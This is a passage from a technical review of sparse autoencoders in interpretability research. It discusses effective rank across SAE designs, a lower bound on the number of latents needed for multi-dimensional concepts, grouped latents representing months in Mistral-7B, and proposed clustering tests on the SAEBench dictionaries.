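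In vision models, the effective rank of matching-pursuit SAEs grew steadily as more latents were allowed to fire, while the effective rank of standard SAEs leveled off. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the matching-pursuit SAE's effective rank rose, peaked and then fell. The ReLU SAE's effective rank fell steadily before leveling off, and the TopK SAE's fell slowly, then sharply once more latents were allowed to fire than during training. So the steady growth seen in vision models may not extend to language models.

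Effective rank also depends on how often each latent fires, so it isn't a cluster count. If one of the four separate latents fires ten times as often as the others, the effective rank drops from 4 to about 2.2, even though no two latents ever fire together. The language experiment also used only one width, so it can't show whether the effect of width changes.

### Latents that fire in groups

Some designs make latents fire together on purpose. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that concepts such as months occupy several dimensions, so an SAE that gives every latent a single direction has to split them. They prove a lower bound on how many latents such a concept needs. If the concept fills $d$ dimensions, at most $k < d$ latents may fire for it, activations have size $t$ and the allowed error is $\varepsilon$,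 then the number of latents is at least

$$C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

for some constant $C$. For a concept in two dimensions with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the allowed error doubles the bound. In three dimensions, it quadruples. But if $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ latents are enough. This fits the L0 trend, since a tight limit on active latents favors many narrow latents that rarely fire together. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that, under an L1 penalty like the one used for GPT-2 Small, adding directions can lower the loss even when $d$ latents already suffice. That proof doesn't cover L0 or TopK training.

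Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE replaces single latents with groups, each with several directions. Only the most active groups fire on a token, and a further penalty limits how many dimensions each group uses. In Mistral-7B, a single group represents the months as a ring in calendar order. Of 8 groups chosen because they respond to month names, 2 account for 67% of the activation on those names, whereas the top 12 of 77 latents chosen in the same way from an ordinary SAE account for 28%. They also report less absorption than in ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, though reconstruction is somewhat worse.

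The clustering procedure would be almost useless on these dictionaries because latents in the same group fire on nearly the same tokens. Their Jaccard similarity is close to 1, so each group would form a cluster. With groups of four, the clustered fraction would be close to 100% at any width, whatever the groups represented. Treating each group as one unit, active if any of its latents is, would show whether separate groups fire together.

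### Testing the trend across designs

Clarke and colleagues counted clusters at several widths in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and suggest comparing BatchTopK, Gated and end-to-end SAEs next. O'Neill and colleagues measured families of co-occurring latents in TopK SAEs at three sizes, but L0 changed along with width. Studies of joint training and of Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and group-based SAEs measured correlation, absorption or effective rank instead of clusters.

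The SAEBench dictionaries are public and could fill much of this gap. They include 126 dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, covering seven designs, three widths and six L0 targets, all trained on the same text in the same order. Running the clustering procedure on them, with a shuffled baseline for each, would separate the effects of the design and the language model. If clusters shrink with width in the ordinary designs but much less in Matryoshka SAEs, absorption is probably a large part of the reason they shrink.
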